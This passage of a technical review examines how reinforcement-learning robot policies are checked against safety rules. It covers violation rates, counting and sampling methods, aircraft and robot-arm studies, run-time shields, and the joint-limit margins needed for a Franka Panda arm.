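The probability of failure *P* equals the violation rate if the inputs are spread evenly over the region. If the input density *p* is never more than *M* times the even density, *P* is at most *M* times the violation rate. In the bin example, if the targets are spread evenly within each side of 2/3, the density above 2/3 is 0.8 ÷ (1/3) = 2.4 times the even density. The bound is then 2.4 × 1/3, or 80 percent, which matches the actual probability of failure.

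Sometimes there is no such *M*. Many robots start every episode from the same posture, so with a fixed target the first input is always the same. That input is a single point with no volume, but the policy may encounter it thousands of times. If all the pieces are proved, the policy cannot break the rule however the inputs are distributed.

A verifier's list of pieces also gives bounds on *P*. The probability of landing in a violated piece is a lower bound, and the probability of landing in a piece that is violated or undecided is an upper bound. For the bin, the pieces from the four cuts put *P* between 75 and 81.25 percent. If someone moves the bin, an engineer can recalculate these bounds with the new probabilities without verifying the network again.

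Finding *p* is difficult. As Marzari and colleagues note in their 2026 survey, a reinforcement-learning policy shapes the distribution of states it encounters, so retraining the policy can change *p* even if the targets stay the same. An engineer could record the inputs during normal work and count how many break the rule. This estimates *P* directly without a verifier, but it has the usual limits of testing.

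In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) compute a related measure for wheeled robots from visited states. At each state on a recorded route, they bound the actions that the policy could choose if each sensor reading were off by up to 0.01. They then simulate nine actions from that range for one time step. Their safety rate is the share of states in which none of the nine causes a collision. The bounds are guaranteed, but simulating nine actions does not prove that every action within them is safe.

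Even this rate does not track collisions closely. In simulation, the best policy had a safety rate of 99.1 percent and collided in 1.7 percent of episodes. On a real robot, its safety rate was 99.2 percent, but it collided in 8.0 percent of 500 trials. He and colleagues attribute the drop in success to sensor noise, motor delays and similar difficulties. Averaging over states also weakens the link between safety rate and collisions, since one bad state among a hundred good ones can end an episode. In simulated episodes that ended in a collision, 94.4 percent of the states still passed the check.

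### The aircraft comparison

The main evidence that violation rates are related to accidents comes from aircraft collision avoidance. In the 2021 paper, Corsi and colleagues trained many networks on an open version of this task and chose six that all reached the maximum reward but had very different violation rates. They used only two rules: never turn left if another aircraft is close on the left, and never turn right if one is close on the right. For comparison, they included a network that satisfies all 15 standard properties for the task.

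| Network | Violation rate on the two rules | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 50% | 14.21% |
| 2 | about 40% | 9.34% |
| 3 | about 30% | 8.22% |
| 4 | about 20% | 5.04% |
| 5 | about 10% | 3.71% |
| 6 | about 5% | 0.72% |
| Satisfies all 15 standard properties | not given | 0.56% |

Reward could not distinguish the six networks, but ranking them by violation rate gives exactly the same order as ranking them by collisions. A random ordering would match with probability 1 in 720. The correlation between violation rate and collisions is 0.98.

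That figure probably overstates how well the method would work on networks chosen at random. Corsi and colleagues picked the six networks so that their violation rates were about ten points apart, and a wide, even spread tends to raise a correlation. Networks from ordinary training might differ by only a point or two. The relation is also uneven. Between the fifth and sixth networks, the violation rate halves but collisions fall to one fifth.

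Corsi and colleagues obtained the collision figures by comparing each network's choices with the correct actions in a published set of dangerous situations, not by simulating flights. A network that turns towards a nearby aircraft breaks one of the two rules and will usually also disagree with the correct action, so some of the correlation is built into the comparison. The violation rate is higher than the collision figure for all six networks, but this does not test the upper-bound claim, because the two percentages refer to different sets of inputs.

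The last row supports the narrower point that a network can satisfy every property on a standard list and still choose wrongly in situations the list does not cover. Corsi and colleagues conclude that two simple rules can be about as informative as 15 detailed ones. The figures of 0.72 and 0.56 percent are compatible with that, but they are reported without the number of situations tested, so it is unclear whether the difference between them is meaningful.

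In his thesis, Corsi adds that a violation rate of zero need not be the goal for rules this broad, since a risky decision may sometimes lead to a better outcome later. This makes sense for aircraft, where turning towards a nearby aircraft could occasionally be the best option. It does not apply to joint limits, because rotating a joint past its limit never helps.

### Exact counting

Calculating a violation rate exactly is harder than finding one violation. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines the rate as the share of points on a grid of inputs that break the rule. To count these points, the method uses a complete verifier to check whether each box of inputs contains any that break the rule and any that obey it. If a box contains both, it is cut in half and each half is checked the same way. Otherwise the whole box counts as safe or as violating. In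 the paper's small example, with two inputs rounded to two decimals, 8,951 of 10,201 points break the rule, or 87.7 percent.

Counting the violating inputs is #P-complete, which means it is at least as hard as every other problem in #P, the class of problems that involve counting solutions when each proposed solution is quick to check. The proof reuses the construction from the Reluplex paper, in which a ReLU network encodes a logic puzzle. Each solution of the puzzle corresponds to exactly one violating input, so counting the violating inputs also counts the solutions.

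Counting violations is at least as hard as ordinary verification, because the count shows whether there are any. It is probably much harder, since a yes-or-no verifier can stop at the first counterexample, while a counter has to account for every part of the region. Like NP-completeness, the hardness result concerns the worst case, but the experiments suggest that counting is already difficult for ordinary networks.

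### CountingProVe

To avoid an exact count of the whole region, the same team developed CountingProVe, which counts exactly in one small box and scales up the result. It works as follows:

1. Sample inputs from the box and keep those that break the rule.
2. Choose one of the inputs, such as a joint angle, and cut the box at the median of its violating values, so that about half of the violations lie on each side.
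3. Toss a coin to choose one side, and discard the other.
4. After *s* such cuts, count the violations in the remaining box exactly, and multiply their share of the original region by 2^*s*.

In the worked example, the violating targets run from 2/3 to 1, so the program cuts at 5/6. Whichever side it keeps contains a violating stretch of length 1/6, and doubling this gives the correct 1/3. If it had cut at 1/2, the left side would give an estimate of 0 and the right side 2/3. Both estimates would be wrong, though their average would still be 1/3.

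The estimate is correct on average because each violation survives *s* coin tosses with probability 1/2^*s*, wherever the cuts are. To get a lower bound, the program runs the procedure *t* times, multiplies each estimate by 2^−β, where β is a small positive number, and keeps the lowest result. By the theorem, this result is no higher than the true violation rate with probability at least 1 − 2^(−β*t*).

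The proof uses Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can exceed a given multiple of its average. Each reduced estimate averages 2^−β times the true rate, so it exceeds the true rate with probability at most 2^−β. The lowest of *t* estimates is too high only if all of them are. Bad cuts can make the bound too low to be useful without making it invalid.

The study used β = 0.02 and *t* = 350, which gives a probability of error of at most 2^−7, or 0.8 percent. Running the same procedure on the inputs that obey the rule gives a lower bound on the safe rate, and so an upper bound on the violation rate. Marzari and colleagues give the interval the same confidence of over 99 percent. But either bound could be wrong, so the guaranteed confidence in the whole interval is 98.4 percent.

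| Network | Free inputs | Exact count | CountingProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network | 2 | 20.78% after 234 minutes | 19.7 to 22.6% after 42 minutes |
| Small test network | 2 | 55.22% after 196 minutes | 54.13 to 57.5% after 34 minutes |
| Small test network | 5 | no result after 24 hours | 48.59 to 52.22% after 124 minutes |
| Small test network | 10 | no result after 24 hours | 74.25 to 77.23% after 300 minutes |
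| Aircraft network 2.7, second standard property | 5 | no result after 24 hours | 2.35 to 5.22% after 240 minutes |

The test networks had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units, about half as wide as the Panda policy's. Exact counting was already infeasible with five free inputs, and the Panda's joint-limit rules have eight. For the larger problems, CountingProVe took two to five hours to produce intervals roughly three to five percentage points wide.

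### Uniform sampling

Anyone who only wants the violation rate can get it much faster by drawing inputs uniformly from the region and running the network on each. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives the number of inputs needed to estimate a share to within *e* with probability 1 − δ:

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2*e*²).

Estimating the violation rate to within one percentage point at 95 percent confidence takes ln(40)/0.0002, or 18,445 inputs. An ordinary computer can run a network as small as the Panda's that many times in less than a second. The formula doesn't include the network's size or its number of input variables, so a larger network makes each run slower but doesn't require more runs.

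Random sampling needs about 11,800 inputs to match CountingProVe's typical interval, which is three percentage points wide at 99 percent confidence. In the aircraft experiments, CountingProVe used three million samples to find the median for a cut. The same number drawn from the whole region would give the violation rate to within 0.08 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. There is little reason to use CountingProVe to estimate a rate, because it is slower and both methods offer only a statistical guarantee.

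In 2020, Corsi and colleagues argued that empirical evaluation gives very imprecise estimates of the safe rate. Their comparison used simulated runs of the policy, which revisit common states and miss much of the region. Their criticism does not apply to sampling inputs uniformly from the region, which also requires no simulator.

Estimating small violation rates takes more samples, but not an impractical number. Measuring a rate of 0.09 percent, the highest average in the Jumping World experiment, to within a tenth of its value would take about 430,000 inputs. However, sampling cannot prove that the rate is zero.

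A yes-or-no verifier can provide that proof, sometimes quickly. In the 2023 study, α,β-CROWN proved in 74 seconds that aircraft network 3.3 never breaks the second standard property. CountingProVe ran for 245 minutes on the same network and property and only narrowed the violation rate to between 0 and 2.54 percent. However, the study also lists network 3.3 among those that break the property, which conflicts with the proof. When violations exist, a verifier such as ProVe also reports whole boxes in which every input breaks the rule, whereas a sample gives only isolated points.

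### Listing the regions

Several newer methods aim to describe where a policy chooses a particular action, usually as a list of boxes. Marzari and colleagues suggest using such lists to collect more training data in risky areas or to build a shield. An exact list is as hard to produce as an exact count, so these methods cover most, but not all, of the region of interest.

PREMAP uses linear bounds on the network's scores, so every input in its boxes leads to the chosen action. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) introduced ε-ProVe. It estimates the range of the scores from samples, as the semi-formal method of 2020 did, but it also uses a statistical theorem to bound how much of a box could be wrong.

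*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) presents RF-ProVe, the latest of the three. The program runs the network on 20,000 sampled inputs and trains many small decision trees to predict where the network chooses the action. Each tree divides the region into boxes. If a box appears to contain only inputs that lead to the action, the program checks whether it already holds enough sampled inputs. If it doesn't, the program tests new ones and discards the box if any test fails.

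The reasoning behind the rule of three also gives the number of tests needed per box. If less than a share *R* of a box leads to the action, *n* = ln δ / ln *R* tests are enough to keep the chance of accepting that box below δ. With *R* = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, each box needs 1,379 tests.

The study compared the three methods on an aircraft collision-avoidance task and three reinforcement-learning tasks. Coverage is the share of the action's true region that the boxes contain.

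| Task and target coverage | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 90% | 90.8%, 15 boxes, 12.8 s | 90.5%, 122 boxes, 0.65 s | 90.5%, 15 boxes, 0.3 s |
| CartPole, 75% | 75.5%, 66 boxes, 32 s | 76.5%, 72 boxes, 2 s | 76.8%, 22 boxes, 4.5 s |
| Moon landing, 75% | 75.1%, 97 boxes, 85 s | 76.5%, 440 boxes, 12 s | 75.6%, 42 boxes, 59 s |
| Flying in formation, 90% | 78.7%, 1,002 boxes, 656 s | 85.0%, 4,929 boxes, 260 s | 90.1%, 136 boxes, 66 s |

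An exact method needed 6,352 seconds and 131 boxes for the aircraft task and could not handle the other networks. The approximate methods stop once they reach the target, so small differences in coverage mean little. The coverage figures are also estimates from 10,000 samples, with a margin of error of at least 1.4 points at 95 percent confidence by Hoeffding's inequality. The methods differ clearly on formation flying, where only RF-ProVe reached the target, and it used far fewer boxes.

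PREMAP's boxes contained no wrong inputs, while up to 0.5 percent of the volume in ε-ProVe's boxes and 0.3 percent in RF-ProVe's was wrong. RF-ProVe's published test limits the risk for each box separately, so across 136 boxes, the chance that at least one contains more errors than allowed could be as high as 14 percent. Testing 2,359 inputs in each box instead of 1,379 would reduce this to 0.1 percent.

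How much these errors matter depends on how the list is used. If a shield blocks the policy only inside listed violating boxes, 90 percent coverage leaves a tenth of the violating volume unprotected. If the shield lets the policy act only inside listed safe boxes, low coverage just restricts the robot more than necessary, but any violating input inside a box could cause an accident. In that case, PREMAP's guarantee is worth its longer running time if its boxes cover enough of the region for the robot to do its work.

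## Experiments on robot arms

The published checks of individual arm decisions cover two tasks, the Panda's reaching task and a surgical task in which a simulated da Vinci arm lifts fat away from a tumour. Researchers at the University of Verona led the work on both and trained the policies in simulation. The use of simulation matters more for the success rates than for the violation rates, because success rates depend partly on how closely the simulator resembles a real arm, while violation rates depend only on the network and the chosen input regions.

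### The Panda during training

For their 2020 study, Corsi and colleagues trained the Panda policy five times with Rainbow, using a different random seed each time. They tracked the success rate and the mean safe rate across the twelve joint-limit rules, then averaged both over the five runs and smoothed the curves over 100 episodes. The safe rates are estimates because the study used sampled bounds. In 2021, Corsi and colleagues repeated the experiment with ProVe and several seeds and found much the same pattern.

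The safe rate was high at the start, before the policy had learned the task, and then followed the success rate as the policy improved. Late in training the success rate stayed high, but the safe rate became unstable and fell overall. Networks from this phase with equal success rates could differ widely in how much of the rules' regions they got wrong. Both papers present the results as curves without a table of values, so the exact size of the drop is unclear.

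Even an untrained network with a fixed ranking of the twelve rotations has an average safe rate of about 92 percent. This is a likelier reason for the high early safe rate than the one Corsi and colleagues give, which is that an untrained policy tends to keep the arm near its starting position. The safe rate doesn't depend on where the arm goes. On this task, 92 percent is therefore a baseline and doesn't show that a policy is safe.

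They attribute the later drop to the policies learning shorter paths and taking more dangerous actions to increase the reward. They saw this in the wheeled robot, which began to pass closer to obstacles at around epoch 25,000. The 2020 paper says only that the arm behaved similarly. The explanation fits the wheeled robot better than the arm, because passing close to an obstacle can shorten a route, but turning a joint past its limit can't unless the simulator allows the joint to go there.

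Forgetting is another possible cause. Rainbow learns from a store of past steps and gradually replaces old steps with new ones. If a good policy rarely brings a joint to its limit, the store will eventually contain few such cases, and further training could change the scores in those cases with little to correct them.

An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. If shorter paths are the cause, the safe rate should fall as the paths get shorter, and a stronger incentive to finish quickly should make it fall further. If forgetting is the cause, permanently keeping in the store some steps taken at the joint limits should prevent most of the drop, even if the paths still get shorter.

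### Two Panda networks, rule by rule

An average over twelve rules can hide which violation rates changed. *Enhancing Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marchesini, 2022), a doctoral thesis from the same group, gives the rate for each rule on two Panda networks. Both were trained with Double DQN, a value-based algorithm that preceded Rainbow, but the second network's training included two changes to the standard method.

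One change lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 as the success rate improved, so each extra step reduced the value of reaching the target by more. The other applied to exploration, when the program tries actions other than the one it currently estimates is best. In a quarter of those cases, a simple controller chose a rotation that turned a joint towards its correct final angle, instead of a random one.

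| Joint | Standard, left limit | Standard, right limit | Modified, left limit | Modified, right limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00% | 78.76% | 0.17% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.12% | 0.00% |
| 3 | 0.31% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 68.33% | 0.27% | 0.50% | 0.28% |
| 5 | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.10% | 0.03% |
| 6 | 0.09% | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.12% |

The mean violation rate is 12.33 percent for the standard network and 0.12 percent for the modified one, but nearly all of the difference comes from two rules. When the first joint was at its right limit, the standard network selected a further turn to the right in more than three quarters of the region. It made a similar mistake when the fourth joint was at its left limit. On the other ten rules, the mean rates are 0.08 percent for the standard network and 0.09 percent for the modified one.

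The standard network also did worse than a network that ignores its inputs and always ranks the twelve rotations the same way. With one of the twelve forbidden, such a network would have a mean violation rate of 8.3 percent.

The safe-rate curves may also have been unstable because individual rules switched between holding almost everywhere and failing on most of their regions. Such a switch can move the average by several points without any general change in how the arm moves. The first joint's right limit alone adds 78.76/12, or about 6.6 percentage points, to the standard network's mean. Publishing a separate curve for each of the twelve rules would show whether such switches occurred.

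The comparison is also weak evidence against the shorter-path explanation. The modified network broke the rules much less, even though its lower discount factor gave it a stronger incentive to finish quickly. However, the controller may have offset the effect of this incentive, because turning each joint towards a permitted final angle never takes the joint past its limit. The thesis does not measure the violation rates with each change made separately.

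Marchesini concludes that better training also led to better behaviour. Although the thesis reports ten training runs with different seeds, it compares the violation rates of only one network of each kind, so part of the difference could be due to chance. The networks probably also differed in how well they reached targets. In a test of the discount change alone, the success rate was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than with a fixed discount factor.

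### Retracting tissue with a surgical arm

Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, applied the same kind of check to a task where leaving the permitted space could injure a patient. The da Vinci system has several instrument arms that a surgeon controls from a console. In an operation to remove part of a kidney, fat may cover the tumour. The policy has to move a gripper to the fat near the tumour, grasp the fat and lift it out of the way.

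The policy's inputs are whether the gripper is open or closed, the gripper's position, the position of its current goal, and the distance between the two positions. Along each of the three axes, the gripper can move 0.5 millimetres forwards or backwards, or stay where it is. Pore and colleagues defined a safe workspace for the approach and another for the retraction. The approach workspace keeps the gripper away from hard structures such as the ribs and the spinal column, but allows contact with soft tissue near the tumour.

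They turned the sides of these workspaces into eleven rules, five for the approach and six for the retraction. The approach has no upper limit on the *y*-axis because there is nothing to hit in that direction. The paper lists the limits but doesn't give an input region and an output condition for each. Presumably the policy breaks a rule if it moves the gripper further out when the gripper is already at a limit.

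The reward at each step increases as the gripper gets closer to its goal, and it is higher after the grasp than before. According to the paper, it ranges from −1 to 0. One policy also received a penalty of 1 whenever the gripper left the workspace or the arm touched an organ. A second policy had no such penalty. Both learned the complete task in about 1.6 million steps using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that directly adjusts the probabilities of the actions.

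| Rule | Violation rate with the penalty | Violation rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Approach, lower *x* limit | 24.4% | 91.4% |
| Approach, upper *x* limit | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| Approach, lower *y* limit | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Approach, lower *z* limit | 9.4% | 61.5% |
| Approach, upper *z* limit | 0.0% | 29.8% |
| Retraction, lower *x* limit | 0.0% | 11.3% |
| Retraction, upper *x* limit | 0.0% | 20.7% |
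| Retraction, lower *y* limit | 0.0% | 75.0% |
| Retraction, upper *y* limit | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Retraction, lower *z* limit | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Retraction, upper *z* limit | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 3.07% | 27.02% |

The penalty reduced the violation rate on all seven rules that the other policy broke. It had almost no effect on how well the policy exposed the tumour. Pore and colleagues started the gripper from a grid of 25 points and measured how much of the tumour's surface a camera could see afterwards. The average was 0.41 with the penalty and 0.42 without it, so neither policy exposed half of the tumour on average. Pore and colleagues suggest that the reward is partly responsible for the low exposure, because it does not penalise the policy for grasping the fat far from the tumour.

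### The claim of guaranteed safety

According to the paper's abstract, formal analysis "guarantees safety with high confidence" and the instruments stay within the safe workspace. The violation rates contradict this for two of the eleven rules. The worst result was for the lower *x* limit during the approach, where the verifier found that the policy makes the wrong choice on almost a quarter of the region. The spinal column, one of the structures the workspace is meant to protect, lies in that direction.

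The nine zeros are much stronger evidence of safety, but they don't fully guarantee it either. The table rounds to one decimal place, so a rate of up to 0.05 percent would appear as 0.0. According to the study, the policy picks its most probable action "with some stochasticity", so it may sometimes choose an unsafe one. The rules also cover only the gripper's position, so the rest of the arm could touch an organ while the gripper stays inside the workspace.

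Pore and colleagues also recorded the states that the penalised policy reached in 1,000 episodes, plotted them beside the inputs that violate the rules, and concluded that the policy rarely encounters such inputs. The plots show only two of the input variables, the gripper's *y* position and its distance from the goal, with sampled values for its *x* and *z* positions. This evidence supports the claim that violations are rare in simulation, but it does not show that they are impossible. Pore and colleagues warn that even rare cases could be fatal on a real robot.

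### Rules left out of training

The study also included three policies that were penalized for breaking only some of the rules, which tests whether learning to follow some rules makes a policy more likely to follow the others. The means in the table below are calculated from the published rates for individual rules. The last column gives the results of the policy without any penalty on the same unpenalized rules.

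| Rules with a penalty | Mean on those rules | Mean on the remaining rules | Policy without any penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both *x* limits and the lower *y* limit, approach | 0.0% | 20.0% | 24.8% |
| Both *z* limits, approach, and the upper *x* limit, retraction | 4.8% | 25.2% | 23.2% |
| The other five retraction limits | 0.3% | 27.7% | 35.2% |

The penalties worked well on the rules they covered and had little consistent effect on the rest. Pore and colleagues write that the three policies never violated the rules used in their training, but their table lists violation rates of 14.3 percent for one of the second policy's training rules and 1.6 percent for one of the third's.

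The policies trained with partial penalties did much worse on some of the other rules than the policy trained without a penalty. The first failed on 100 percent of the region for the upper *z* limit during the approach, compared with 29.8 percent for the policy without a penalty. The second failed on 100 percent of the region for the lower *x* limit during the retraction, compared with 11.3 percent. Pore and colleagues suggest that the policies compensated for one set of limits by moving unsafely near others, but say this needs further study.

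Each policy may simply have moved in the same direction at both ends of an axis. The first policy always broke the rule at the upper *z* limit and never at the lower one. During the retraction, the second always broke the rule at the lower *x* limit and never at the upper one. A policy that always moves in one direction would satisfy one of the two rules perfectly without having learned anything about the limit, so the rates for opposite limits should be read together.

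The same reasoning explains why a partly trained policy looked bad here, whereas the untrained Panda policies looked good. The penalised surgical policy had a mean violation rate of 39.31 percent after 400 epochs, halfway through training. It has three choices along each axis, one of which moves outwards at any given limit. A network that ignored its inputs and always made the same randomly picked choice would therefore have an expected violation rate of 33 percent, compared with 8.3 percent for the Panda's twelve rotations. Violation rates from tasks with different numbers of actions are not comparable without such a baseline.

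### Choosing among trained policies

The simplest use of a violation rate is to decide which trained network to keep. In his thesis, Corsi recommends making this selection after training and before the robot is put to use. This fits the Panda results well, because many networks from late in training had similar success rates but different safe rates. The selection need not reduce performance, since every candidate has already passed the success test.

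Suppose an engineer has saved 20 Panda networks that all complete at least 95 of 100 test episodes. Each network has twelve violation rates to estimate, which makes 240 in total. By Hoeffding's inequality, testing about 46,000 random inputs for each rule on each network gives 95 percent confidence that all 240 estimates are within one percentage point of the true rates. This takes about 11 million runs of a small network, which an ordinary computer can complete within minutes. The engineer then needs a formal verifier only for the few networks whose samples contain no violations.

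The mean is a poor way to choose the final network, because it can hide a rule that the network always breaks. Ranking the networks by their worst rule would avoid this. Pore and colleagues propose giving more weight to rules whose violation would do more harm, which makes sense for the limit near the spinal column.

Selection can only find a policy without violations if training has produced one. Both of Marchesini's networks had violations, as did all five seeds in the Jumping World experiment. We also have no direct evidence from arms that a network with a lower violation rate hits its limits less often in operation. The Panda and tissue-retraction studies do not report how often the arms hit their limits, so the main support for this link is still the comparison of aircraft networks.

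### Penalties based on violations

A penalty in training can produce better candidates, as the surgical experiment showed, but its size is hard to choose. Corsi's thesis cites work in which agents ignored a requirement when the penalty was too small and found only poor policies when it was too large. It also cites work in which even good algorithms struggled once the reward included more than three behavioural requirements. Pore and colleagues may have avoided this problem because their eleven rules all describe staying inside a workspace, so one penalty covered them all.

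Corsi argues that training by gradual numerical improvement can't realistically produce a policy that never breaks its requirements. He therefore treats the requirements as soft constraints during training, which the agent may occasionally ignore, and leaves the strict requirements to verification afterwards. The nine zeros in the surgical study suggest that training can sometimes come very close to full compliance with simple rules.

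An ordinary penalty provides information only when the robot breaks a rule. In *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues (2026) give earlier feedback by estimating what fraction of a region of the state space would lead the policy to break a rule, and penalising the agent accordingly. The policy can then be penalised for bad choices in neighbouring states that it has not visited. Exact verification would be too slow to repeat throughout training, so the method bases the estimate on samples and gives a probabilistic guarantee on it.

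Marzari and colleagues report that their method led to fewer unsafe states and better performance than existing methods on standard benchmarks and real-world robot navigation tasks. They did not test it on an arm. On the Panda, the method could penalise a network for ranking a forbidden rotation highest even if the arm never reached that joint limit during training, which would directly address forgetting.

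Training on the violation rate makes it less useful as an independent test. The surgical policies that were penalised for breaking only some rules had low violation rates on those rules and high rates on others, so a low rate on a trained rule is weak evidence of how the policy behaves otherwise. Engineers could keep some rules out of training and use them only for the final check, as they do with test data. They would still want to train on any rule whose violation could cause serious harm.

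### Looking up violating regions at run time

An engineer can keep ProVe's list of violating pieces and check it while the arm works, instead of changing the policy. The simple controller from 2021 searches the whole list before each step. At a violation rate of 12 percent, the search would take 1.02 seconds, about a hundred times as long as the step.

Most of this delay comes from how the program stores the list. ProVe's successive cuts form a tree, and at each cut, comparing one input with the cut's position shows which side to follow. Even a piece that results from 56 cuts takes only 56 comparisons to find, however many other pieces there are. The tree may still need a lot of memory, and it has to mark undecided pieces as potentially unsafe, or the controller could miss a violation.

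Looking up stored regions, however fast, helps little with joint limits because they are so simple to check directly. Stored regions are more useful when the run-time check takes a lot of computation, for example when a shield has to solve a logical problem to find a safe action.

Verification-guided shielding, a later method, uses the regions in this way. Before deployment, a verifier separates the inputs for which the rules are proved from those for which they may fail. At run time, the shield is active only for inputs in the second group, and the policy acts alone on the rest. This preserves the shield's protection if the first group contains no violations, and avoids most of its computation if the second group is small. The published tests used a two-dimensional grid world and a wheeled robot that navigates without a map. The method would suit an arm whose network has almost no violations,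 but Marchesini's standard network would need the shield on most of the region at two of its joint limits.

### Later arm studies

Few, if any, studies from 2025 or 2026 appear to verify single decisions of a robot-arm policy. The recent work of this kind described so far, including FEARL and the study by He and colleagues, used mobile robots. The 2025 survey by Manganaris and colleagues divides the verification of robot policies into abstractions of the environment, reachability analysis, certificate functions, and run-time monitoring with falsification. It has no separate category for checks of single decisions.

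The results on robot arms come from a few studies with overlapping authors, who wrote the rules, trained the policies and developed the verification tools. Their choice of rules strongly influences the results. Joint limits and workspace boundaries are easy to express as boxes of inputs, so success with them does not show that the method would work for handling objects or avoiding people. The Panda networks were also small and received exact coordinates, not camera images.

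A larger study of the same Panda task would now take fairly little compute. Researchers could train dozens of networks, publish the rate for each of the twelve rules throughout training, and run a current verifier on the best candidates. They could also test Corsi and colleagues' explanation for the late drop in the safe rate by recording path lengths and how often each joint reaches its limit.

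## From one decision to a whole movement

The arm experiments all used one-step verification, which checks single decisions without a model of what happens next. Closed-loop verification covers whole movements. Given a set *X*₀ of starting states, it checks whether the state *s*ₜ stays out of the unsafe set at every later time *t*. The result depends on the robot as well as the policy, because each action changes what the policy observes next.

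A closed-loop guarantee is closer to what an engineer needs, but much harder to obtain. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can be robust at every step and still cause an accident when small errors add up. Only three of the methods in their overview table reason about more than one step. For joint limits, however, a one-step proof can be enough.

### The joint-limit induction

Assume the following about one joint of the Panda:

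1. It starts within its limits.
2. Each step turns it by at most *w* degrees.
3. The robot executes every command exactly.
4. The policy never chooses the outward rotation when the joint is within *w* degrees of a limit.

Then the joint never leaves its range, however long the arm runs. Let *q*ₜ be the joint's angle after *t* steps and *L* its upper limit, and suppose *q*ₜ ≤ *L*.

- If *q*ₜ ≤ *L* − *w*, one step cannot carry the joint past the limit, because *q*ₜ₊₁ ≤ *q*ₜ + *w* ≤ *L*.
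- If *q*ₜ > *L* − *w*, the policy does not turn the joint outward, so *q*ₜ₊₁ ≤ *q*ₜ ≤ *L*.

Either way, the joint is still within its upper limit after the next step. Since it started within that limit, it stays within it by induction, and the same argument works for the lower limit.

The argument has to cover all six joints at once, because the rule for the first joint applies only to inputs where the other joints are within their ranges. If the second joint left its range, the proof for the first would no longer apply. The target's scaled coordinates must also stay between 0 and 1.

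A verifier establishes only the fourth premise, because the other three are about the robot. Both of Marchesini's Panda networks, which violated some of the joint-limit rules, fail that premise.

### The width of the band

Checking only whether a joint is exactly at its limit is not enough, because the joint can step over the limit, as the first joint does when it turns from 165 to 167 degrees. This check works only if the joint's possible angles form a grid that includes the limit.

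A joint that starts at an even angle and moves in 2-degree steps stays at even angles. Franka Emika's *Panda Technical Data* (2018) lists even limits for joints 1, 3, 4 and 5, so these joints land on their limits exactly. Joints 2 and 6 have odd limits. From an even start, joint 2 goes from 100 to 102 degrees and skips its limit of 101. A policy could obey the exact-limit rules for joints 2 and 6 and still move them past all four of their limits.

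The rule therefore has to cover a band, which for the first joint is the input *x*₀ from 0.994 to 1. The table gives each joint's band and the distance the joint needs to stop from full speed, which matters once the arm has momentum.

| Joint | Range in degrees | 2-degree band as a share of the range | Stopping distance from full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −166 to 166 | 0.60% | 9.0° |
| 2 | −101 to 101 | 0.99% | 18.1° |
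| 3 | −166 to 166 | 0.60% | 13.6° |
| 4 | −176 to −4 | 1.16% | 10.8° |
| 5 | −166 to 166 | 0.60% | 13.0° |
| 6 | −1 to 215 | 0.93% | 9.8° |

The band adds a ninth free input, but that input's range is so narrow that it barely widens the bounds, and a verifier would rarely need to split it. Together, the twelve bands cover about 9 percent of the full input box.

An outward step from exactly 164 degrees lands on the limit and does no harm, so the band can start just beyond 164 degrees. The limit is also within the real arm's permitted range, but only by a tiny margin. Franka Robotics' *Robot and interface specifications* requires the angle to be strictly less than 2.8973 radians, or 166.003 degrees.

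### Sensor error, delay and momentum

If the joint's angle reading can be off by up to *e* degrees, a joint 2 degrees from its limit may appear to be 2 + *e* degrees away, so the band has to be *w* + *e* wide. The region also has to include scaled inputs above 1, because a joint near its limit may appear to be past it. Errors in the target's position don't matter as long as the coordinates stay in range, because the rule covers every target.

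For the Panda, this allowance is probably small. Franka Emika gives a path deviation of up to 1.25 millimetres. If all of that deviation came from the first joint, with the arm at its full reach of 855 millimetres, the joint angle would be off by 0.08 degrees. With the hand only 200 millimetres from the axis, it would be off by 0.36 degrees.

If the policy acts on a reading that is *k* steps old, the joint may have moved by *kw* degrees since then, so the band has to be (*k* + 1)*w* wide. A delay of one step doubles the width to 4 degrees.

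Momentum is the largest problem, and it also suggests that the step itself may be unrealistic. Corsi and colleagues' arm turns 2 degrees in about a hundredth of a second, or about 200 degrees per second. Franka Emika allows the first joint to turn at up to 150 degrees per second, and Franka Robotics limits commands to about 125. At the highest permitted acceleration, a 2-degree turn that starts and ends at rest takes about 0.1 seconds. An arm that waits for each turn to finish satisfies the third premise but averages only about 21 degrees per second.

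If the arm does not wait, it can still be moving when it reaches the band. A joint moving at speed *v* that brakes at rate *a* travels a further *v*²/(2*a*) before stopping, which gives the stopping distances in the table. Choosing another rotation does not stop the joint at once, so the band has to include this distance.

Adding the allowances gives a band that is safe but can be wider than necessary. For the second joint, the band must be about 22 degrees wide to cover one step of delay, an error of 0.1 degrees and the full stopping distance. When the joint moves slowly, it therefore stops about 20 degrees short of each limit and loses a fifth of its range.

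A band that depends on speed wastes less of the range. For the Panda's successor, the Franka Research 3, Franka Robotics calculates the highest permitted outward speed from the remaining distance *d* to the limit:

*v*(*d*) = min(*v*max, max(0, √(2*ad*) − *v*₀)).

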